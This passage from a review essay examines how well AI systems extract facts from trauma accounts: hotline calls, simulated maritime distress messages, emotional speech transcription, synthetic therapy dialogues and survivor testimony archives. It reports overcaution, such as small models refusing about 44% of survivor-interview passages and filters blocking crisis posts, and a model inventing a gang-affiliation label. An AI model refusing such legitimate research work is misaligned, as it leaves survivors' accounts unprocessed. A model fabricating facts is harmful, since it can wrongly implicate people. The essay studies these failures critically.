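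The best models were better at identifying high-risk calls than at-risk ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people talk directly about a method or a plan but express milder suicidal thoughts in the same words as general distress. A system will probably have most trouble with the vague statements that a record should mark as uncertain.

### Ongoing and past danger

None of these hotline labels separates a danger that is present now from one that is over. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) does this for Reddit posts. Mental health professionals labelled 600 test posts for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, rape and domestic violence, and marked each as ongoing or past. If both applied, they marked only "ongoing". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of the posts.

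Domestic violence was harder. GPT-5 and Claude each found 23 of the 25 ongoing cases, but each also marked 15 other posts as ongoing violence when the professionals hadn't. GPT-5 found 25 of the 33 past cases and Claude found 30. Some of GPT-5's 15 false positives may have been past violence that it mistook for ongoing violence, but the published scores don't show which labels it confused. The professionals also had trouble agreeing. When two of them labelled the same 60 posts, their kappa was only 0.41 for ongoing domestic violence and 0.48 for past, although kappa is unstable when a label is rare.

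The test probably favours the models somewhat. A psychologist reviewed 131 of the 600 human labels because GPT's and Claude's answers differed from them, and could change any that seemed wrong. Labels that matched the models' answers didn't get the same review, so mistakes shared by the humans and the models could have gone uncorrected. But the models' scores on child abuse may be unfairly low, because the professionals counted it only when the perpetrator was an adult, while the definition in the models' instructions mentioned only the victim's age.

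Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 14 of the posts because its safety filter blocked them as prohibited content. Its exact-match score is 78.2% if those posts are excluded, as in the main results, and 76.3% if they are counted as errors. In a system that reads survivors' accounts, a block like this would produce an empty record, and the most graphic accounts may be the most likely to trigger it.

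Reddit posts are also written, and nobody interrupts the writer with questions. The professionals ignored anything that happened to someone else, such as a friend choked by her husband, but emergency callers often call about another person.

The woman's call would get the label "domestic violence, ongoing", which is correct but doesn't show that the attack happened on Monday and the man is outside now.

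### Yes/no labels and extracted facts

LogiDebrief comes closer to producing a structured record than the hotline tests do, because it completes a whole form about each call. It answers each check with "yes", "no", "refused" or "not applicable". "Refused" distinguishes a caller who wouldn't give an address from a call-taker who never asked. On 1,244 real calls that experts had already reviewed, LogiDebrief with GPT-4o scored an F1 of about 95% on individual checks and 94% on whole forms, where every answer had to be right. GPT-4o with worked examples and extracts from the manuals, but without LogiDebrief's step-by-step logic, scored about 88% on individual checks and 59% on whole forms.

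A drop like GPT-4o's is normal, because one mistake makes the whole form wrong. It is surprising that LogiDebrief had no drop, since that would mean nearly all of its mistakes fell in the same few calls. Professional call-takers also rarely skip a step, so the real calls contain few failures for a system to detect. To get more failures, the researchers generated 13,200 simulated calls in which the call-taker knew only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the requirements, and the scores were similar.

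These scores measure the call-taker's conduct. The software extracts the address to look it up on a map, but the study scored whether the call-taker had asked for and confirmed the address, not whether the software had copied it correctly.

The Auto311 study scored extracted values, including locations, names and descriptions of vehicles. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the researchers' own system, trained on similar calls, scored 0.93. On newer calls, they scored 0.63 and 0.86. The scale combines shared keywords with similarity of meaning, so it sensibly gives credit for "on the 2525 West End Ave" when the correct answer is "2525 West End Ave". It may also give partial credit for an address with the wrong house number, which would not help an ambulance crew.

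Yes/no labels are therefore better at exposing poor extraction than at confirming good extraction. A model that misses a suicide plan is unlikely to record its method and timing, so a low score on the label suggests that the detailed record is also poor. A high score is much weaker evidence that the record is accurate. A model can correctly answer "yes" to the question about a plan because it has mistaken an attempt three years ago for an intention tonight, and a correct "no" does not distinguish a caller who denied having a plan from one who never discussed it.

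The Hangzhou forms contain some of the missing detail. Operators record the plan, its time frame, the number of earlier attempts and the date of the most recent one, but PsyCrisisBench reduces this to four yes/no answers. Researchers with access to the forms could check a sample of these entries against the recordings, then score models on them to find out how often a model that correctly answers "yes" also gets the method, date and intention right.

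## Experiments that alter an account on purpose

A model's score on hotline calls can show that it got a call wrong, but seldom why. The caller may have been crying, on a bad line and speaking a second language all at once. To find out which of these caused the error, a tester can change one thing about an account while keeping the facts the same.

Comparing different recordings is a poor substitute for altering one account on purpose, because the recordings may differ in more than emotion. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives word error rates for older transcription software on a collection of recorded conversations: 22.8% for angry speech, 29.5% for sad, 36.3% for neutral and 38.9% for happy. The rate for neutral speech was probably higher than for angry speech because the neutral utterances were shorter. The software did badly on short utterances, and 60.5% of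 the neutral ones had ten words or fewer, compared with 44.8% of the angry ones.

Suppose a tester has 200 accounts and makes a second version of each, adding pauses and restarts. The effect on a field is:

effect = share of altered accounts with the field wrong − share of original accounts with it wrong

If the address is wrong in 10 of 200 original accounts and 34 of the 200 altered versions, the alteration raises the error rate by 12 percentage points. Comparing the individual pairs might show that 30 addresses went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Adding pauses is unlikely to have helped, so those 6 probably mean that the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Running the unaltered accounts twice would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

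The tester also has to know the correct record for the altered version. The correct record usually stays the same, but not always, as these changes to the woman's call show.

| Change | Altered version | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | "He had a, he had a knife" | Unchanged |
| Tone | The same facts in a flat, formal style | Unchanged |
| Order | Her ribs before the argument about keys | Unchanged |
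| Order of a correction | "Monday" first, then "no, Tuesday" | The day becomes Tuesday |
| Contradiction removed | She never says she didn't see a weapon | Weapon becomes "stated" |
| Noise | A lorry drowns out the word "knife" | Weapon becomes "none seen" |

Noise is awkward to score because the correct output depends on whether a person can still hear the word in the altered recording. A model that misses an audible "knife" has made an error, but one that records a knife when nobody could hear the word has guessed.

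### Distress calls from imaginary ships

Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *SeaAlert*, applied this design to distress calls at sea. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model much less capable than those of late 2026, write 1,872 radio messages, split equally among distress calls, urgent messages, safety warnings and routine traffic. Some were formal, some were informal, and others were relayed by a third party. For each message the model also filled in the vessel's name, call sign, nine-digit identity number and position, the number of people on board and the nature of the incident. These values became the reference record, so nobody had to annotate the messages.

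Software then read the messages aloud in 109 voices. The researchers added radio noise at two levels and transcribed the noisy audio with Whisper. The word error rate was 29.6% at the medium level, where the speech had about 16 times the power of the noise, and 36.2% at the high level, where the speech had about four times the power.

Those rates are realistic. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, ran Whisper and a newer system, Qwen3-ASR, on real police radio from Baltimore and Chicago and found word error rates between 34% and 44%. Simulated noise that matches the overall rate may still damage different words.

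Atia and colleagues compared pattern matching with GPT-4o-mini for filling in the fields from the noisiest transcripts. Pattern matching used fixed rules, such as looking for nine digits after the letters "MMSI". GPT-4o-mini was given written instructions but no examples, and it did better on every field. For the last column of the table, a person separately judged whether the noisy transcripts of 48 messages were still consistent with the reference values.

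| Field | Pattern matching | GPT-4o-mini | Still consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of incident | Declined moderately with noise | Strong gain | 92% |
| Position | Nearly useless | Among the largest gains | 92% |
| People on board | Fairly stable | Strong gain | 73% |
| Vessel name | Its easiest field | Substantial gain | 48% |
| Identity number | Nearly useless | Among the largest gains | 19% |
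| Call sign | Nearly useless | Among the largest gains | 17% |

A description of a fire can usually be understood despite a few wrong words, but a call sign, flat number, surname or car registration is wrong if any character is wrong. Such errors also occur in real telephone calls, even when nobody is in distress. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,456 calls to American health insurers from 2024. The system that collected information during the calls got the insurance agent's name wrong in 10.8% of them, the reference number in 12.9% and the group number in 9.8%.

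The model's advantage over pattern matching is credible, but the scoring favoured it. A value counted as correct if it was at least 70 out of 100 similar to the reference. A nine-digit number with two wrong digits scores about 78 and would pass. So would "ABC-134-MMS-I-123", which the model gave for the call sign ABC1234. The identity number in the published sample messages is always 123456789. If many of the other messages use it too, a model could restore a garbled number by guessing that sequence.

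The scoring also left out fields with no reference value. A model would have lost nothing for inventing a number of passengers when the caller had mentioned none, but it lost a point for leaving a stated value blank. This rewards guessing, which is the wrong incentive for a record of an assault.

Tomeratia's project page for *SeaAlert* gives an example of how noise can distort a distress message. The opening "MAYDAY, MAYDAY, MAYDAY" was transcribed as "maybe, maybe, maybe", and the fishing vessel *Ocean Explorer* became the "Oceanate Spoiler". The extracted record had no location and no number of people on board, although the transcript still contained the coordinates and the words "six persons on board", so the extraction step lost those details. A tester who saw only the finished record couldn't have told the extraction errors from the transcription errors.

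The project page gives word error rates of about 20% and 25%, lower than the paper's for the same noise levels, and names a different speech synthesizer. It may describe an earlier version. Either way, the amount of damage in a simulation depends heavily on the voice and software used.

The experiment shows how radio noise affects extraction, but not how a speaker's fear does. None of the voices sounded frightened, and the researchers chose settings that made the speech clear, so every difficulty came from the radio channel. A real sailor on a sinking boat might shout, run out of breath or break off to help someone.

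### Transcribing distressed speech

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of their transcripts from the speech recognition system Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often when speakers left longer silences, which matters for callers who stop talking because they are crying or hiding. The transcripts date from 2023, so the error rate may have changed.

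More recent evidence suggests omissions are a larger problem. The version of Whisper that Harrington and colleagues tested was meant to reduce invented text, and in about an hour of speech they found only one error resembling an invention, a 15-word remark that the software wrote twice. But it once skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, which is long enough for the woman to give her address and mention the knife. It also got "Bradford" right only 12 times out of 16, once writing "Brazil" instead. In 17 otherwise correct passages it swapped one pronoun for another, such as writing "both of you" for "both of us", which can change who did what to whom in an account of an attack.

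A system can't rely on transcription software to flag its own mistakes. Chaparala and colleagues tried to discard bad police-radio transcripts using the software's confidence scores. At the usual cut-off, this removed less than two hours out of about 24, and in most of their tests the remaining transcripts were nearly as inaccurate as the full set. Asking a language model whether each transcript sounded plausible worked better, but it doesn't protect against the errors that Harrington and colleagues found hardest to notice, because those made sense.

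The broadest recent measurements come from Hume AI, a voice software company. Its *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested 40 transcription systems on new recordings with human transcripts. The table gives the range of word error rates for the ten best systems.

| Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4–7.0% |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English | 6.6–13.0% |
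| Sad, pained, bored or anxious speech | 7.7–11.8% |
| Speech over music | 2.6–4.0% |
| Speech over noise | 12.5–19.5% |

Each row uses different recordings, so comparisons between rows are only rough. Noise seems to cause more errors than sadness, and accent matters about as much as emotion. Anger and fear were surprisingly easy. The best system had an error rate of 4.2% on intense negative speech and 7.8% on intense positive speech, such as laughter and excitement. Hume AI suggests that angry and frightened people pronounce words more like neutral speakers than laughing people do.

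That may be true of the recordings but not of emergency calls. The emotional clips came from online videos and lasted about five seconds on average. The company's software suggested the emotion labels, and people then reviewed and corrected them. A person in a video labelled "fear" may never have been in danger. A caller whispering in a cupboard would be much harder to hear, and a caller shouting from across a room might be too. Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *BERSting at the Screams*, recorded emotional and shouted speech on smartphones and found that transcription got worse as the speaker moved away from the phone.

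Wu and Lee (2026), in *ASR for Affective Speech*, came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. They took sentences from audiobook recordings and had three speech synthesizers say each one in angry, happy, neutral, sad and surprised voices. A transcription model had a word error rate of about 1.6% on the original human readings and averaged 3.7%, 6.5% and 9.4% on the synthetic versions, depending on the synthesizer. Most errors were wrong words, not missing or added ones.

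That increase can't all be attributed to emotion, because the comparison is between human readers and synthetic voices, and the synthetic average includes the neutral versions. A fairer test would compare each synthesizer's sad voice with its own neutral voice. Wu and Lee also found that many of the clips conveyed little emotion, and their study didn't include fear. The study is good evidence that the manner of speaking can change a transcript when the words stay the same, but its figures can't be applied to a terrified caller.

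Stress may make a caller's accent harder for software to transcribe. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites work that trained Whisper on Jamaican Patois and cut its word error rate from 89% to 30%. It also argues that stress pushes speakers towards the broadest form of their dialect. If so, software that copes with a Jamaican caller on an ordinary day may fail when she calls about a fire. Experiments that alter accent and stress separately would miss this, so testers also need recordings that combine them.

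Harrington and colleagues avoided overlapping speech by using extracts with only one speaker, because transcription software often attributes words to the wrong person. In an emergency call, this error could turn the call-taker's question "Did he have a knife?" into a statement by the caller.

### Changing the tone, the wording and the order

Even in typed accounts, style can affect a model. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces, and made some messages more hesitant or more dramatic. The models' treatment advice changed, and overall they became less likely to direct patients to care.

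This result should concern anyone using a model to judge urgency, but it isn't evidence about extraction. The model might have extracted the same symptoms from both versions but still judged the hesitant patient's case less urgent. Asking it to list the facts before giving advice would show where the difference arose. If the two lists matched, the fault would be in the judgement.

Wording can also matter because models rely on particular words. Ships in mortal danger are supposed to say "Mayday", and lesser emergencies have their own signals. For the maritime test, researchers trained two classifiers to sort messages by severity, then replaced these signal words with a neutral marker. According to Tomeratia, the macro F1 of a simple classifier based on word counts fell from 0.674 to 0.444, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.664 to 0.520. On the unaltered messages, both classifiers were right every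 time a signal word was present, but only about 51% of the time when there wasn't one.

Those classifiers are old, and current models probably depend much less on single words. The experiment is still worth repeating on newer models, because frightened people often don't use the expected word. A caller may say that her partner "got funny with me" when she means he hit her. A tester could replace "attacked" with several such phrases in the same call and check which ones still produce an entry under "injury" or "act".

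The researchers also wrote 15 messages to trick the classifiers. Four denied that there was an emergency, and each classifier got only one of those right. Neither recognized any of the three messages that described a drill. RoBERTa was right about 6 of the 15 and the simpler classifier about 4. Fifteen messages are too few to give a reliable rate, but the failures on denials matter for a record that has to distinguish "he had a knife" from "he didn't have a knife".

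Shuffling the order of events needs more care than changing the tone, because a model might put the events back in a sensible sequence, as Georgiou and colleagues' readers tended to do. That would help if the model correctly worked out that the argument about keys came before the attack, but it would be harmful if the woman had described two separate arguments and the model merged them into one.

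To test whether a system can follow events told out of order, a tester could take a written account with a known sequence and rewrite it to begin at different points, adjusting phrases like "before that" so they stay accurate. A good system should return the same dates and order of events for each version. If a shuffled version no longer makes the order clear, the system should report the order as unknown. Scoring the order separately from the facts would show whether a model finds every event but puts them in the wrong sequence.

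A program can easily put "um" in every tenth sentence, but realistic hesitation is hard to imitate. In accounts by people with PTSD, the breaks may cluster at the worst moment, which is often where the narrator describes the act, the weapon and the injury. Evenly spread hesitations would miss most of these details, which the system has to extract, so the test would underestimate the errors that hesitation causes.

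### Synthetic trauma conversations

Researchers can ask a model to invent accounts instead of altering real ones. This protects survivors' privacy and lets researchers create as many versions as a test needs. *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN and Sherrill, 2025) does this for prolonged exposure, a PTSD treatment in which patients repeatedly describe their trauma in detail. It contains 3,000 conversations, covering six stages of therapy for each of 500 invented patients. The patients range in age from 18 to 80 and have experienced 20 types of trauma. Clinical experts praised the conversations' emotional depth but suggested changes to make them more authentic.

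*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 therapy conversations written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 200 transcripts of real sessions. Speakers took turns in much the same way in both sets, but what they said was very different.

| Measure | Real sessions | Synthetic sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per utterance | 68.7 | 22.9 |
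| Spread of utterance lengths (standard deviation) | 135.9 | 18.5 |

Real patients sometimes spoke at great length, but the model almost never wrote turns that long. The researchers merged consecutive turns by the same speaker in the real transcripts, which made those turns longer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The published test statistic implies that in nearly every possible pairing of a real session with a synthetic one, the real session had the longer average utterance.

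A system could do well at extracting facts from the synthetic conversations and still lose track of a real one. A model has few places to look for a fact in a 23-word reply, but a patient who talks for several minutes may mention an injury, return to it, correct the date and drift to another event before the therapist speaks again.

BN and colleagues are too generous about other results. They report that measures including the coherence of the trauma narrative and emotional intensity showed "strong alignment" with real sessions, because the p-values were below 0.001. But their test looks for differences between groups, so a tiny p-value means the real and synthetic sessions differed. For narrative coherence, the statistic implies one group outscored the other in about 92% of pairings. The test found no clear difference on the measures they describe as needing work, such as the fall in distress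 over a session.

The researchers also removed pauses and laughter from both sets before comparing them, so the study doesn't show whether the synthetic patients hesitated convincingly. A manual review found subtler faults in the therapist's lines. In one conversation, the therapist interrupted a patient's account to praise a "really powerful insight", which can sound kind but breaks the treatment's rules.

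Even realistic therapy sessions would differ from emergency calls and asylum interviews, because the patient is describing a familiar event to someone trained to help. Like the hotlines' yes/no labels, synthetic conversations are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. A system that confuses two assaults in a short, orderly dialogue will probably also confuse them in a real survivor's account.

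### From cause to frequency

Random variation aside, an experiment that changes one feature can show that the feature caused the errors. It can't show how many errors to expect in use, because that also depends on how common the feature is:

extra errors per 100 accounts = effect in percentage points × share of accounts with the feature

In the invented example, hesitation added 12 percentage points to the error rate for addresses. That would mean about 0.6 extra wrong addresses per 100 calls to a service if 5% of its calls contain hesitation that severe, and 4.8 if 40% do. The experiment measures the effect of hesitation, but only a sample of the service's own calls can show how common such hesitation is. The maritime messages can't show how common distress is either, since the researchers chose to make a quarter of them distress calls.

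The effect may also be a different size outside the experiment. Hesitation might add 12 points on a clear line and 30 on a noisy one, because noise leaves the software fewer surrounding words to work with. Results from controlled recordings have failed to transfer before. *TRIDENT* cites a study in which software recognized emotions with 63% accuracy in the laboratory and 45.6% in real emergency calls.

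Testers can narrow this gap by altering real recordings they have permission to use. Adding traffic noise to a genuine call changes only the background and keeps the caller's fear, pauses and accent. Testers can't easily take the fear out of a genuine call, but an actor could read the transcript calmly. If a system extracts the right address from the actor and the wrong one from the caller, something other than the words caused the error.

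## Survivor interviews and testimony archives

Real survivors often speak at length, unlike the synthetic trauma patients that BN and colleagues studied, who almost never did, and archives hold thousands of survivor interviews. *The Shape of Testimony* (Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski, 2026) compared 1,668 English-language interviews with Holocaust survivors, 1,000 from the USC Shoah Foundation (founded in 1994) and 668 from Yale's Fortunoff archive (dating from 1979). The Shoah Foundation interviews average about 23,400 words and the Yale ones about 13,600. Both archives transcribed the interviews by hand and marked who was speaking, so researchers can use them to test how well a model reads a very long account without the added errors of speech recognition.

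### The order of a testimony

Interviews in both archives mostly start with childhood, move on to persecution and then to the ghetto, the camps or hiding, and end with liberation and life afterwards. *Computational Analysis of Character Development in Holocaust Testimonies* (Shizgal, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also found that survivors in the Shoah Foundation's interviews tell events in close to the order they happened. The archives are therefore a poor test of whether a system can sort out a jumbled account, because software that assumed people always describe events in order would do well on most testimonies. On the emergency call, the same software would wrongly put Daniel's arrival outside the building before the attack.

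Some of the order in survivor testimonies comes from the interviewers. The Shoah Foundation trained hundreds of interviewers to follow detailed guidelines, and they interrupted more and asked more "what", "who" and "when" questions, especially early on. Yale's small group of interviewers let survivors talk with little guidance, and topics in their interviews started earlier, overlapped more and lasted longer. Yale's interviews are therefore better material for testing how AI handles order. The closing minutes of Shoah Foundation interviews may also help, because survivors usually end by going through family photographs, which probably takes them back to people from the start of the story.

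### Survivors' journeys

In *Unsupervised Location Mapping for Narrative Corpora*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) asked models to read a whole testimony and list the places where the survivor had been. A town that only a relative visited didn't count. A forest counted if the survivor hid there, but not if they only passed through. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did this for 402 Shoah Foundation testimonies for about $7.

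The researchers could check very little of this output because they had reference lists for only six testimonies. One list came from the archive's index, in which experts tag each minute of an interview. One annotator also made lists for all six testimonies and another for three of them, using the same instructions as the models. Each score below is an edit distance, which is the number of places someone would have to add or change to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the reference list. Extra places don't raise the score, and 0 is a perfect match.

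| Source of the list | Average number of places | Distance from archive index | Distance from annotator A | Distance from annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive index | 10.6 | – | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Annotator A | 20.2 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 |
| Annotator B | 36.0 | 0.29 | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.7 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| o1-mini | 11.7 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
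| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's lists of places were closer to each annotator's than the annotators' lists were to each other, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that the models are about as close to people as people are to one another. That conclusion depends on distance scores that don't seem to match the definition of the measure. GPT-4o listed about 10 places per testimony where annotator B listed 36, so it must have left out roughly 70% of B's places, yet its distance from B is only 0.39. The figures make more sense if the researchers divided by the length of the shorter list. In that case, 0.39 means that about four in ten of GPT-4o's places had no match in B's list, and the score barely reflects the places GPT-4o left out.

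A missing place is not always a mistake, because how important a place must be to the story to be listed is a matter of judgement. The two annotators disagreed about this, and one listed nearly twice as many places as the other, even though both worked from detailed guidelines that the researchers had revised several times.

Wagner and colleagues describe the models' difficulties but do not count them. Survivors often used partial names that several towns share, and sometimes nothing else in the interview showed which town they meant. Borders changed during their lives, so the same place could belong to Czechoslovakia in one testimony and Germany in another. A person had to correct the software's list of duplicate names. The most common wartime move in the results, with 20 occurrences, was from Auschwitz to Birkenau. Birkenau was part of the Auschwitz complex, so some of these moves may only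 be a survivor switching to a more exact name.

In one published journey, the model lists Bratislava, Budapest, Brooklyn and then Auschwitz. Its instructions asked for places in the order of the testimony, with sentence numbers and no dates. The survivor may have jumped ahead to talk about life in America, or the model may have made a mistake. A reader who took the list for an itinerary would think the survivor reached the United States before Auschwitz.

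### Whose fact it is

A record also has to attach each fact to the right person. Laato, Kanerva and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Extracting Social Connections from Finnish Karelian Refugee Interviews Using LLMs*, using interviews with families who had to leave eastern Karelia when Finland lost it to the Soviet Union. About 300 interviewers spoke to the families between 1968 and 1970, and a series of books printed the results as 89,339 short entries. The models had to list the husband's and wife's hobbies and club memberships separately.

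These entries are easier to extract information from than testimonies because the interviewers wrote them in the third person, few exceed 500 words, and hobbies are not a painful subject. However, an entry doesn't always make clear which spouse it is describing, and Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

GPT-4 Turbo scored an F1 of 88.8% on 200 test entries. Llama 3 70B, an open model that an organization can run on its own computers, scored 87.7%. Two human annotators scored 96.9% and 85.6% against the version they had agreed on. That comparison slightly favours the humans, because their own answers went into the agreed version.

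The researchers then reviewed GPT-4's errors on another 200 entries. It had omitted 37 items and added or misread 22. In 21 other cases its answer was correct but worded so differently that the scoring software missed the match. It assigned 17 items to the wrong spouse, all in one complicated entry.

An average hides this pattern. Seventeen errors are only about 2% of the items, but one family's record was badly wrong. The woman's call involves her, Daniel, her children and her mother, and a system that confused her with Daniel could record her as the attacker in every field that names a person. Sending several accounts in one request may also increase the risk of mistakes. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.5% to 82.2% when Laato and colleagues put three entries in each request instead of one.

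### Interviews with men who survived shootings

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 21 Black men whom a hospital in the Washington area had treated for violent injuries. A researcher conducted the interviews between 2013 and 2015. They lasted about an hour and averaged 11,500 words. Three Black women (a student and two research staff) read them and identified 11 main themes, such as masculinity and violence in the community. They were coding themes, or ideas that recur across interviews, rather than extracting facts such as who injured each man, where and when.

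The researchers gave the same job to two small Llama models from 2024, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose models that run on affordable hardware and kept the interviews on university servers. They cut most of the interviews into short pieces and asked the models for the themes in each piece. They then used software to compare meanings, and counted a suggested theme as a match if it was similar enough to one a person had identified.

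In one experiment, the models refused an average of 44% of requests. They most often cited the violence, calling the men's descriptions too graphic or declining to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", although the prompts identified the user as a researcher studying survivors. Passages about race and sex also led to many refusals, even though the original study was partly about sexual behaviour. As much as 65% of some men's accounts went unused.

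Dialect made things worse. Many of the men spoke African American English, and passages containing the n-word almost always produced a refusal, even though the men weren't using it as an insult. The smaller model sometimes listed words such as "get" and "like" as themes. This wasn't a controlled test, and passages with the n-word may also have been more violent. A tester could change only the word or the grammar and see whether the refusal goes away.

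The study's quality scores did not reflect the refusals. The best runs of both models found all 11 themes identified by human analysts, though they needed about 3,000 and 7,000 suggestions. Across 118 experiments, the share of refused requests had almost no correlation with the share of themes found. Zhu and colleagues infer that the themes were well represented in the passages the models did process. That is probably right, because all 21 men can talk about masculinity and the models need to identify it only once. In extraction, however, if a model refuses the passage where a man names the street on which he was shot, the other interviews cannot supply that detail.

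The models also made things up. The smaller model labeled one theme "Gang Affiliation Codes: Blood Gangs", but the passages behind it were mainly about fights and injuries. A police record with that entry could harm a man who had never mentioned a gang.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently use language models to code such interviews, and suggest that larger models may not do much better. Their evidence doesn't support claims this broad, since they compared a very small model with a small one. But their choice of models was realistic, because a charity that can't send survivors' interviews to an outside company may have to use similar ones.

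### Refusals by newer models

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence points in both directions.

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, gave 11 models transcripts from 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. Fewer than 0.5% of the answers were unusable. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two that Zhu and colleagues used, so the same model refused a large share of one set of trauma interviews and almost none of another. The responders were mostly older men answering questions in a clinic, and the prompt asked for a clinical score in a fixed format. The subject of trauma alone can't explain the refusals, so the language, the level of violence or the wording of the request must have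 mattered.

For newer systems, a filter in front of the model can matter more than the model itself. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud service to look for signs of self-harm in invented therapy conversations. They first had to replace the service's standard content filter with one that let violent and suicidal language through. The system then correctly identified every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm.

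*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several recent models on 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests. A filter stopped 794 prompts before they reached Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Of these, 517 were labelled harmless in the tests, about 9% of all the harmless prompts. Filters stopped 146 prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol and none to Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates don't carry over to survivors' accounts, because test writers often make harmless prompts look suspicious on purpose, but survivors may use the same alarming words.

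Refusals also vary by developer and by wording. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%, while Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing. Those figures are based on only 12 harmless questions. Amazon's Nova Pro refused under 1% of all the questions under one framing and 87% under another. Biology is a special case because developers worry about weapons. The evidence on sexual violence is thin. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarizes a study in which Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to respond to sensitive scenarios. CRADLE BENCH found that Gemini's safety filter also blocked some Reddit posts about crises.

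A low refusal rate can still do damage. None of the 20 models in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) refused more than 1.7% of questions about military rules, but the refusals tended to fall on high-stakes subjects such as the treatment of detainees. Long interviews add to the problem because software often processes them in pieces. Zhu and colleagues' finest division cut an average interview into 249. If a model refused 1% of the pieces at random, the chance of an interview losing at least one would be:

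1 − 0.99²⁴⁹ ≈ 0.92

Refusals cluster around violent passages, so they would affect fewer interviews than if they were spread evenly, but each affected interview would lose more, probably including the parts about the attack. A blank left by a refusal also looks the same as one left because the narrator never mentioned the fact. The record therefore needs a separate mark for passages the system did not process, so that a person can read them.

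The results of a single test won't stay current for long. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek and found that they shifted with policy changes the companies hadn't announced.

### Why severity scores don't test extraction

Kaliosis and colleagues measured how well models could estimate PTSD questionnaire scores from transcripts, not how well they extracted information. Each responder talked for about seven and a half minutes about their life and the effects of the attacks, then rated 17 PTSD symptoms on the questionnaire. On 187 transcripts, GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the responders' own scores, compared with 0.44 for two trained graduate students.

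This is a good result, and much better than Giuliani and colleagues got from children's accounts. The adults were talking partly about how they were coping, so their words may have reflected their symptoms more directly. But a model can estimate severity well and still get the facts wrong. If it wrongly identified a responder's colleague as the person trapped under rubble, its severity estimate might not change.

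The two students who rated the accounts agreed almost perfectly (0.96), but their ratings matched the questionnaires only moderately. They had evidently read the accounts in the same way, and the accounts didn't contain everything the questionnaire asked about. A reference record for extraction should include only what a careful reader can find in the account.

Some of the models' gains had little to do with how well they read. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B how scores were distributed in this group, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8, but its correlation hardly changed (0.44 to 0.45). The model had learned what a typical score looked like. Guessing the group average for everyone would have given an error of 8.9 points, lower than that of six of the eight large models in the basic test. Llama also did better when it estimated the total directly than when it scored four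 groups of symptoms and the researchers added them up, but a system that produces records has to get the separate parts right.

### What the archives can't settle

Testimony archives seldom come with an independent record of what happened to the narrator. Documents may confirm a deportation or a date of liberation, but none of these studies checked such documents, so their scores measure how closely the extracted information matches the narrator's account. Trainin and colleagues acknowledge that survivors' memories vary in accuracy, and argue that testimony matters because people can learn from it what living through the events was like.

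The Shoah Foundation recorded most of its interviews with Holocaust survivors between 1994 and 1999, about half a century after the war, and many survivors had probably told parts of their story before. If accounts become more orderly with time, as some trauma studies suggest, archived interviews will have fewer gaps and sudden jumps than emergency calls or first police interviews.

The reference labels are often one reader's interpretation, especially for anything less concrete than a place. Shizgal and colleagues had annotators read short passages and decide whether the survivor was practising their religion and whether they expressed belief. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a passage concerned religion, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.74, but much less on what it showed (0.48). GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.55 for practice and 0.64 for belief, and some of the answers counted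 as errors may be readings that another annotator would have accepted. Because the researchers had limited access to GPT-4.1, they based their account of how survivors' faith changed on a smaller model, which scored only 0.43 and 0.45.

Models have also been trained on a great deal of text about the Holocaust. The move from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz was among the most common that Wagner and colleagues extracted. If a survivor said that a train took her from Theresienstadt to "the camp", a model might well fill in Auschwitz. It would often be right, but the survivor hadn't said it. A model has no such history to draw on when two people are the only witnesses to an assault, so a good score on Holocaust testimony may overstate how well it would do on the woman's call.

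## Systems already used on such accounts

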